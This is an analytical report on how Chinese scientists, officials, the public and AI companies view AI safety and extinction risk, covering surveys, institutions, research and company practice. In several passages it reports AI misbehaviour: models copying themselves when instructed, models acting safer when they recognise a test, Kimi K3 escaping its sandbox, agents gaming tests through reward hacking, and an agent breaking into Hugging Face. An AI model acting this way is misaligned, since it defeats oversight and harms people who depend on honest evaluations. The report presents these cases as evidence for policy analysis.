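In May 2023, Zeng and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement.

Since October 2023, Yao has helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which senior Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue joint statements. At the first meeting, near Oxford, he and three other Chinese computer scientists signed a statement calling for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious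 cyberattacks on its own, and misleading its developers about any of these. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, also signed the Beijing statement.

By the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the group was describing deception as something that had already happened. The participants stated that some existing systems showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' efforts to control them.

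Several of China's best-known scientists have signed statements that make strong claims about extinction. Their signatures are poor evidence of how widespread the concern is, because the same small group of people appears repeatedly. Xue signed two of the first three statements from the dialogues. Zeng also served on the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report* that Bengio led, and Yao was a senior adviser for its interim edition.

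### How China got a safety institute of its own

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts soon wanted a counterpart. Several said so publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024, in reply to comments by the US-based physicist Max Tegmark. After the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight that July, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutions and websites. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and he later became head of a safety institute for the city of Beijing.

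The solution was a network that left the rival bodies in place, CnAISDA, which its founders presented in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua, whose address and telephone number it uses, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues were most surprised by a fifth member, CCID, an industry ministry institute that coordinates semiconductor and other industry associations and has done little work on AI. They suggest it may be there to provide support services, or to argue for development against the safety specialists.

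The differences from the British institute were large when Singer and colleagues examined CnAISDA in mid-2025:

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A new government body | A network of existing institutions with government support |
| Resources | £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff | No staff or budget of its own that outsiders could identify |
| Testing | Tests frontier models itself | None; several members run their own tests |
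| Main purpose | Testing and research, with some international work | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a single point of contact and its members more standing in China, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, still thought the network faced serious obstacles to turning its members' ambitions into influence.

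The network presents itself a little differently to foreigners. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of its founding statement proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warning but doesn't mention thresholds. Setting a threshold means saying in advance what level of danger would trigger a response, so the English version is a stronger commitment. Both versions mention existential risk and call for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. That call is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open models in the same month.

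### From 15 papers a month to 57

Chinese scientists' technical research is better evidence of what they care about than their speeches, because research takes months of work. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous half-year and named 11 key research groups. Its July 2026 edition counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, and named 28 key groups, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Twenty of those groups are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

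The increase is almost fourfold in two years, although a single month can be unusual and Chinese researchers are publishing more on AI in general. The podcast host estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce 50 to a few hundred papers a month. That is a very rough guess, but it suggests that the Chinese field is only a few times smaller. Paper counts also don't show whether companies used the results.

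Much of the work closely follows Western research. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication, one of the red lines from the Beijing dialogue. They gave an open-weight model from Meta and another from Alibaba the tools to run commands on a computer, and instructed them to make working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. Because the researchers told the models to copy themselves, the result shows what they could do but is little evidence of what they would do unprompted. The models also had access to their own files, so they did not have to steal them from a guarded server. Even so, anyone could download these models at the time, and stronger ones were available.

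*Evaluation Faking* (2025), also from Fudan, examines whether models behave better when they recognise a safety test, a problem that TC260 took up a year later. The researchers compared models of different sizes and kinds, and looked in their reasoning for signs that they had recognised the test. Models with stronger reasoning recognised tests more often and then gave safer answers. If this holds in general, safety scores become less trustworthy as models improve.

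A third line of work could matter for China's open models. At an event around the 2026 World AI Conference, a speaker presented a way to confine hazardous abilities to certain "experts", the specialised parts of a model that switch on only for some inputs. A developer could then turn off or remove those experts. If the method worked, a company might publish a model without the part that contains knowledge of pathogens, leaving users no such knowledge to unlock. The speaker's group has not published a paper on the method. An American team working with Anthropic released a similar one that July.

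China has few independent safety researchers outside this university system. They have "basically no money", according to a ChinaTalk newsletter essay by Nick Corvino, cited by EconoTimes. Chinese law also requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through a local partner. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea can find a rich donor and pursue it for years, whereas Chinese safety researchers usually have university careers to protect. This may help explain why they prefer to work on making models follow clear rules rather than on more speculative questions, such as what values an AI should have. The podcast host asked repeatedly whether anyone was working on a Confucian approach to alignment and found nobody. One professor said that his generation were all engineers who had never really studied philosophy.

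### Advisers or ambassadors?

The prominence of Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng may mean that they are persuading the leadership that AI is dangerous, or that the leadership finds them useful because foreigners like to hear from them.

Several facts support the second reading. CnAISDA had no domestic powers, its website appeared to exist only in English, and its best-known champion is a retired diplomat. Singer and colleagues believe the founders' concern is real but that the government backed them mainly to secure a place in international discussions. Lee judges that people who work on frontier risk have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

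In support of the first reading, Singer and colleagues cite Xi's call for monitoring and early-warning systems in April 2025, two months after the Paris launch. They think the CnAISDA group may have influenced him. The timing fits, but the Third Plenum had already asked for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety in July 2024, so officials could have carried the phrase over from disaster management without any help from AI scientists. Xi's 2024 public letter praising Yao is also weak evidence, because it honoured Yao's scientific work, not his views on extinction.

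Appointments are harder to explain as a show for foreign audiences. The government had no need to put Zhou Bowen in charge of TC260's working group on AI safety if it wanted him only for that purpose. Xue's committee wrote the principle on human control two years before Xi adopted it. AI Safety in China also reports that one legal scholar wants the state to have the power to pause AI that poses existential risks. The legislature doesn't have to heed this proposal, but the proposal is part of a domestic debate about Chinese law and would do little to impress foreigners.

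In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in an outlet this authoritative. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the idea in Gao's 2021 paper had now appeared in a journal that party officials read.

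The scientists therefore seem to have influenced which dangers officials recognise more than what companies must do about them. China still has no binding test for loss of control, and scientists with access to the leadership do not necessarily use it to argue for one. Gao, who taught the Politburo about AI, argued in Hong Kong two weeks after the *Qiushi* warning that development should come first.

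## What do surveys and document comparisons show?

The share of Chinese respondents who saw AI as a danger to human existence was 17% in one survey and 68% in another. The surveys used different samples and different questions, and the wording probably explains much of the gap. The respondents were students, researchers and members of the public. Nobody appears to have published a survey of Chinese officials or company heads on these questions, so the results are better evidence about the circles the elite comes from than about the elite itself.

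### Students at two elite universities

Corvino and Li (2024) ran the most detailed survey, reported in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. In April 2024 they questioned 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University. Graduates of both often rise to senior posts. They recruited students through message boards open only to current students and paid each person 3 to 20 yuan. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not be typical even of students at these two universities.

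Few of the students feared AI. Four in five agreed that it would do more good than harm. Only 17% agreed that it could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. One reason may be that only half expected AI ever to become more intelligent than people.

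Even so, 85% of the students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed (the 85% is misprinted as 31% in the summary at the top of the article). Far fewer, 35%, supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, and 43% opposed it.

Sixty-one percent of the students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Corvino and Li also conclude from this that most students think safe AI requires this cooperation. But students who expect AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also disagree with the statement, so the share who see cooperation as necessary could be lower.

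The questions on regulation and cooperation were the most political, and the answers matched the government's preferences. Students gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, so some may have answered cautiously. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Survey*, one of the two surveyors recalled that the students they dealt with seemed relaxed and mostly amused. Support for regulation is also high in the United States, where polls cited by Corvino and Li put it between 55% and 82%, so the Chinese figure does not have to reflect fear.

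### How wording moves the answer

The pause question came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Zeng Yi signed it, as MIRI notes, and his own institute, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, then polled Chinese opinion on it. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), by Zeng and three colleagues, reports 566 anonymous online responses collected by 4 April. Most respondents already used large AI models, so this was not a sample of the general public either.

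Zeng's team gave people more choices than Corvino and Li did. In their survey, 27.4% of respondents backed the pause in the letter and another 5.65% wanted a six-month pause on all large-model research, so 33% favoured some pause. Another 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought one would not work. Support was almost the same as among the students Corvino and Li surveyed a year later, but outright opposition was 12 points lower. The samples are too different for a firm conclusion, but some of the students who disagreed with a pause may only have thought it impractical.

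Zeng's team also asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model "used in social services", and 90.8% said yes. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause and 81% supported the framework. The framework question didn't mention any drawbacks or specify what the framework would contain, so a developer who said yes could have had in mind content filtering, a light registration scheme, or tests for loss of control. The result is good evidence that few Chinese professionals object to regulation in principle, but it doesn't show which regulations they would accept.

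American polls from 2023 found that between 51% and 61% of respondents favoured a pause, well above either Chinese figure. The comparison with the students is unfair in one respect, because the Americans answered while the letter was still in the news. But Zeng's respondents answered even sooner after it appeared and were no more supportive of a pause than the students.

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed 1,032 people between May and July 2021, about 29% of whom worked in AI research or development. The paper defined "strong AI" as AI that matches or surpasses people in every kind of thinking, and 68% of respondents said that such AI would pose an existential risk.

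Corvino and Li had instead asked how worried the students were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". Someone who thinks superintelligence would be dangerous, but doubts that anyone will build it, could answer yes to Zeng and Sun's question and still tell Corvino and Li that they were not worried. The AI specialists in the 2021 sample do not account for its higher figure, since they were less convinced of the danger than the other respondents. The way the questionnaire was distributed may have mattered more, because Zeng's team shared it partly through their own WeChat contacts, who probably had an unusual interest in the subject.

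In the same survey, 77% said that people should develop strong AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of the sample thought strong AI was an existential risk but still said people should develop it. Gao Wen's position, which looked odd in the previous section, may be quite ordinary among educated Chinese.

In Zeng and Sun's survey, 2050 was the most popular choice for when strong AI would arrive, and 89% of respondents chose some date, counting "after 2120" as one. Corvino and Li misread that total, reporting that about 90% expected strong AI only after 2120. The sample also included 63 scientists who held honours from China's main AI and computing societies. About 5% of them expected AI that acts on its own to reach human level by 2030, while 21% thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly. They answered more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so their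 views on timing are probably the most out of date.

### Researchers with Chinese degrees

International surveys of AI researchers rarely report Chinese respondents' answers separately. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) is an exception. It reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and splits some results by the country of a respondent's first degree. The table gives average scores, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

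| Question and scale | Degree from China | Degree from the US |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety research (0 to 4) | 1.98 (42) | 2.48 (56) |
| Importance of making AI safe and aligned with human values (0 to 3) | 2.53 (23) | 2.19 (31) |
| Importance of treaties on lethal autonomous weapons (0 to 3) | 2.57 (25) | 2.41 (38) |
| Support for researchers working on such weapons (−2 to 2) | −0.89 (41) | −1.24 (65) |
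| Support for work on surveillance for intelligence agencies (−2 to 2) | 0.21 (43) | −0.34 (65) |
| Trust in the Chinese government to shape AI in the public interest (0 to 3) | 1.30 (14) | 0.14 (27) |

The Chinese graduates knew less about safety research but rated alignment at least as highly. With groups this small, only the gap in trust is clearly too large to be due to chance. The gaps on familiarity and surveillance are borderline, and the others could easily be due to chance.

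Zhang and colleagues asked respondents about weapons for the military of the country where they did research, and very few did research in China. Most of the Chinese graduates were therefore probably judging work for a foreign military, so their opposition is not evidence that engineers in China would refuse to work for the PLA.

A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), collected 4,260 responses from researchers around the world in June and July 2024. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. About 8% of those who gave a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China, but the paper doesn't report their answers separately. The questionnaire was only in English, which would have put off some Chinese researchers.

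### An optimistic public

Surveys consistently find that the Chinese public is hopeful about AI. In a 2022 Ipsos poll cited by Corvino and Li, 78% of Chinese respondents thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. More recently, the polling firm Edelman also found a wide gap, according to *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025).

Jeffrey Ding urged caution about such comparisons in ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, which included more than 3,700 face-to-face interviews in China, only 9% of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines to mostly cause harm over the next twenty years. But about 20% said they didn't know, far more than in the United States, and the pollsters left out Xinjiang and Tibet. People can also be enthusiastic about AI in general but wary of a particular use. In another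 survey that Ding cites, 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a smaller comparison of Germany and China, covered specific outcomes. Chinese participants rated AI surpassing human intelligence as fairly risky, but all of them gave misuse by criminals the maximum score. Such agreement suggests that only a handful of people rated each statement, so the result is weak evidence.

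Censorship could affect these answers even if every respondent was honest. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that censors have removed online posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media have likened concern for taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. People who seldom see bad news about AI may sincerely think well of it, and an anonymous questionnaire would not correct for that.

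### Comparing what the two countries publish

Because there are so few surveys, researchers often turn to documents. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American texts collected in April 2024. They chose national policies, standards and company papers written mainly for domestic readers, and left out international declarations. They read each text line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages, each by the risk or governance approach it discussed.

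They then graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant that there was a shared understanding but with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting stakeholders |
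| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Overlap was at least moderate on seven of the eight risks but on only eight of the 13 governance approaches. The two approaches with strong overlap are undemanding, since hardly anyone opposes consulting stakeholders. Liability and limits on computing power, which could cost companies a great deal, both had weak overlap.

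Documents given a moderate grade for agreement can still differ greatly. Both countries' texts mention chemical hazards, for example, but CAICT's benchmark classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, and tested what a model would say. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing a list of questions and still fail the American one. American companies had also promised independent testing, whereas Alibaba presented it as an option for firms that could not do their own.

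The two sets of documents are also poorly matched. Companies wrote 48% of the Chinese passages, and the Chinese texts also included two draft laws by scholars. Of the American passages, 85% came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which his successor has since rescinded. The comparison is therefore partly between Chinese corporate white papers and a presidential order. Two of the researchers graded each topic independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they disagreed.

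The grades are also too old to be a good guide to where the two governments agree. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about self-replication and evasion of human control in the Chinese documents, but far more in the American ones. They finished their analysis before TC260 published its first framework and two years before Xi spoke of loss of control. Chinese documents have since moved closer to the American ones of 2024 on that subject.

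### Can texts stand in for beliefs?

Official texts have not matched survey opinion on AI risk. In 2021, most of Zeng and Sun's respondents already saw an existential risk, three years before TC260 wrote about machines seizing control. In April 2024, only five months before TC260's warning, most students at the two universities dismissed the danger. Anyone relying on official texts would have underestimated concern among Zeng and Sun's respondents and overestimated it among the students.

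The students most often ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as the top risk of AI (27% of first choices), which would also have been hard to guess from official documents. They may have been thinking of companies as well as the state. Privacy was the one risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap.

Texts also leave out private discussions. Tsinghua CISS reports that Chinese and American experts have quietly continued unofficial (Track II) talks on loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures.

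However, a text can be more useful than an opinion poll for predicting what a regulator will do, because companies have to satisfy a standard whatever its drafters privately believe. Readers can sometimes learn more from successive drafts than from the final version. In early 2024, TC260's safety requirements for generative AI mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted the reference. That September, the committee warned of the same danger in its voluntary framework. The drafters clearly knew about the risk, but they may have thought it was too remote for a standard, too hard to test, or another agency's job.

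## What do Chinese AI company leaders say about safety, and what do their companies do?

Nobody has surveyed the heads of Chinese AI companies, so the evidence consists of speeches, a leaked transcript and what their companies do. They mostly talk about AGI as a goal and seldom as a danger. Their companies showed little safety work until the second half of 2026, when some began to commission outside tests, release model weights in stages and weaken their models' hacking abilities. Beijing was tightening its demands in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the leaders' own concern.

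### AGI as a goal

Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, gives no public speeches and has no social media account, according to *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人* (沈, 2026). The fullest record of his views is a transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, which leaked that July. The technology site Huxiu published it as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The text was produced by speech-recognition software and tidied up by an AI, and it did not identify the speakers. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that a Chinese newspaper obtained a record of the meeting and cited verification by an institution involved in the investment. The gist is probably right, but I would not rely on the exact wording.

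In the transcript, Liang describes progress towards AGI as a staircase. Last year's stage was step-by-step reasoning, and this year's is agents. Next comes continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as an employee does. AI then begins to improve itself and help people build better AI, and robots come last. According to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (ifeng Finance, 2026), he called this a "gradual singularity".

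Liang also talked a great deal about restraint, which Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, thought unusual in a technology founder. By this Liang meant giving up profit and side products, such as video generation, to improve the odds of reaching AGI. None of the five headings in Huxiu's summary of the talk concerns safety. A DeepSeek paper that Liang co-wrote does warn that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

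Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. He said he feared that AI was improving too slowly.

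Part of the explanation may be how these leaders define AGI. In the Chinese laboratories that Graylin visited in July 2026, AGI meant AI "smart enough to do human work", and it was one long-term goal among several. An executive who thinks of AGI as a very good worker has no obvious reason to fear it. The danger remains under this definition, though, because AI research is also human work, and a system that could do it could speed up its own development.

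Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered another reason for calm in September 2026. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. According to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), an Oxford researcher agreed with his premise. But it was already doubtful, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during a cybersecurity test by the American firm Frontier Security. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that a joint American and British evaluation put K3 about six months behind the American frontier. At that distance, Chinese companies should expect to meet the same problems within a year even if they don't speed up.

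The leaders of Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, are the clearest exception. In 2024, Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines, which ruled out AI that improves itself without human approval. Tang Jie, a Zhipu co-founder, said in late 2026 that self-improving AI would require international cooperation to guarantee safety for "not just one country, but for all the world" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed the scientists' Shanghai statement in July 2025. The investor Zhang Hongjiang said in a September 2026 interview that developers should put more effort into testing models than into "expanding the boundaries" of what they can do (Yicai Global, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026).

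For Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, the companies' conduct is a better guide than anything their leaders might say in an interview.

### Promises without thresholds

Zhipu made the most demanding promise when it joined American and other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an American evaluation group, lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, Zhipu was still saying that it was developing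 a plan for existential risk.

The domestic pledge of December 2024 requires less. Its 17 original signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu, promised to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models and support research on frontier safety. CAICT and an industry alliance collected the signatures. By July 2025 five more companies had joined (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE), and the organisers had revised the text. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), the signatories now also promised to prevent unspecified risks in "frontier fields". A website listed 43 practices for carrying out the pledge, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company did.

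In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a set of risk thresholds that companies can choose to use. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between systems. For each risk, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. The laboratory tested 18 models and found that none had crossed a red line, though some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. It repeated the exercise the following February in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which also presents ways to reduce the risks.

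The laboratory has no evident legal power to demand a rival's model before release. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection as Graylin, also points out that the laboratory develops and sells its own models, so its competitors have a reason to refuse.

### From F grades to system cards

By July 2026 the companies' safety promises had produced little that outsiders could see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F. In December 2025, Zhipu and DeepSeek had each received a D, and the best American companies only a C+. Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents and a survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A low grade can therefore reflect secrecy as much as carelessness,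 though it is fair to give one to a company that discloses nothing about its safety work. The institute also campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk.

Developers rarely published safety reports. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026, which found reports for only 3.6%, or about 31 models. Several large companies then changed their practice within a few months.

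Zhipu went first with its GLM-5.3 model, which it put through security reviews before releasing the weights in stages. Concordia AI was reporting on the staged release by 10 September, and by 22 October anyone could download the weights. A staged release gives the developer time to watch how people use a model and to change or withdraw it before the weights are fully public.

Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that had got around its sandbox. This costs the company some revenue, since customers also pay for models that find security flaws in their own software. The news came less than two weeks after Beijing proposed export controls on these capabilities, so Moonshot may have been preparing to comply.

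DeepSeek published work on reward hacking in agents, which Concordia AI described in October. During training, a model earns a reward for completing tasks, and it may learn to collect the reward without doing the work. For example, a coding agent might alter the test its program is supposed to pass. Any company that sells agents wants to stop this, because customers don't want software that only appears to work. Safety researchers worry about a larger version of the same problem, in which a capable system pursues its reward in ways its developers never intended. A commercial laboratory will therefore do safety research on reward hacking without anyone asking it to.

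DeepSeek also commissioned an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Tencent went further and published an 81-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. ByteDance set up a new safety department, whose importance will depend on whether it can delay a product.

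Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in July that Alibaba's closed models were a business decision, so keeping this version closed does not look like caution.

### What the tests found

Concordia AI has run the most systematic public comparison, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, since late 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it covers 15 leading developers from China and abroad in four fields: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability tests include exploiting software flaws and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The safety tests include whether the model refuses harmful questions and whether it resists 31 known ways of getting around its safeguards.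 The Risk Index combines the two scores, so a model with strong abilities and weak safeguards scores worst, and a new model can score worse than its predecessor just by being more capable.

In the first report, the highest Risk Index rose over the previous year in every field, by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology and 50% for loss of control. The risk scores of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen peaked and then fell in the three misuse fields, while the score of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Nationality explains only part of these differences, because the model family whose loss-of-control risk rose sharply was Grok, from the American company xAI.

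Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety on loss of control had stagnated. By 12 August, Concordia AI was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so new tests may account for some of the increase.

The split is unsurprising given how companies work. A developer can train a model to refuse a list of dangerous questions, such as how to make a nerve agent, as Chinese companies already do for political content. There is no such list for loss of control. The first report treated dishonesty as a warning sign, measured by whether a model contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe, and only four models scored above 80 out of 100 for honesty. Training a model to pass such a test may only teach it to recognise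 tests, which the Fudan researchers had already seen stronger models do. Customers and police also notice when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, but they rarely see a model mislead its developers.

The stagnation is weaker evidence about loss of control, since a dishonest model would not necessarily try to escape. More direct tests are starting to appear. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of losing control were already present and measurable.

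CAICT's tests have more official standing, but the public learns less from them. In July 2025 it tested how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu handled coding, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. In it, Ding also corrects his earlier conclusion that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk to hallucination, saying he had missed these tests. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models and offered them certificates. Companies can advertise good results, but anonymous reporting does little to help buyers avoid dangerous models.

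### Why give the weights away?

Chinese companies gain a good deal from publishing their models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and outside developers have built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Just Security. Some of those developers will later buy Alibaba's cloud services. An admired open model also attracts investors and staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of chips, so it helps them that users can run open models on their own hardware.

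Liang told his investors that open source means giving up some profit. He may be giving up less than this suggests, because DeepSeek prices its service to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, and he says that price is too low for anyone else to make money hosting the same model. Robin Li adopted openness later. He argued in 2024 that closed models were better, but Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

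The Chinese state has its own reasons to promote open models. They spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries and support the domestic chip industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. They also let foreign governments and companies use advanced AI without depending on an American supplier that could raise its prices or cut them off, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever Washington or Beijing decides.

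The Straits Times reported in September that developers also argue for open models on security grounds, because defenders can inspect, adapt and run them themselves. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, an American proprietary model refused to help with the defence, so the company ran Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 itself. Lawfare quotes Hugging Face staff as saying that they did in hours what would usually take days, and no sensitive data had to leave the company.

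The argument against releasing models openly is that attackers can download them too, and nobody can recall them. Open release does little extra harm if a model is no better at hacking or biology than those already available. The first open model to pass a dangerous threshold is a greater risk, because every user gets the new ability at once, before defenders have had time to prepare. According to Lawfare in 2026, such a model could be months away for hacking.

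This objection applies most strongly to Liang's position. According to the transcript, DeepSeek will continue to publish its strongest models and won't keep a better one for itself. His roadmap also leads to models that improve themselves. If he meant both, DeepSeek would one day publish a self-improving model. A promise to share everything made sense when the main worry was that a few companies would monopolise AI, but it leaves DeepSeek no way to respond to a bad test result.

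### What the October export controls change

Beijing has started to take part in that decision. From June 2026 the commerce ministry led closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China.

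On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. It would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict another 26, in AI, biomedicine and solar power. Officials called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). For a company with foreign users, the effect depends on how it reaches them:

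| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered, even if the model itself is controlled |
| Putting a model with restricted technology on servers abroad | Covered |
| Open release and licensing for overseas use | Possible after registration; DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed it |
| Technology for generating malicious code | Export banned |
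| Technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Export restricted |

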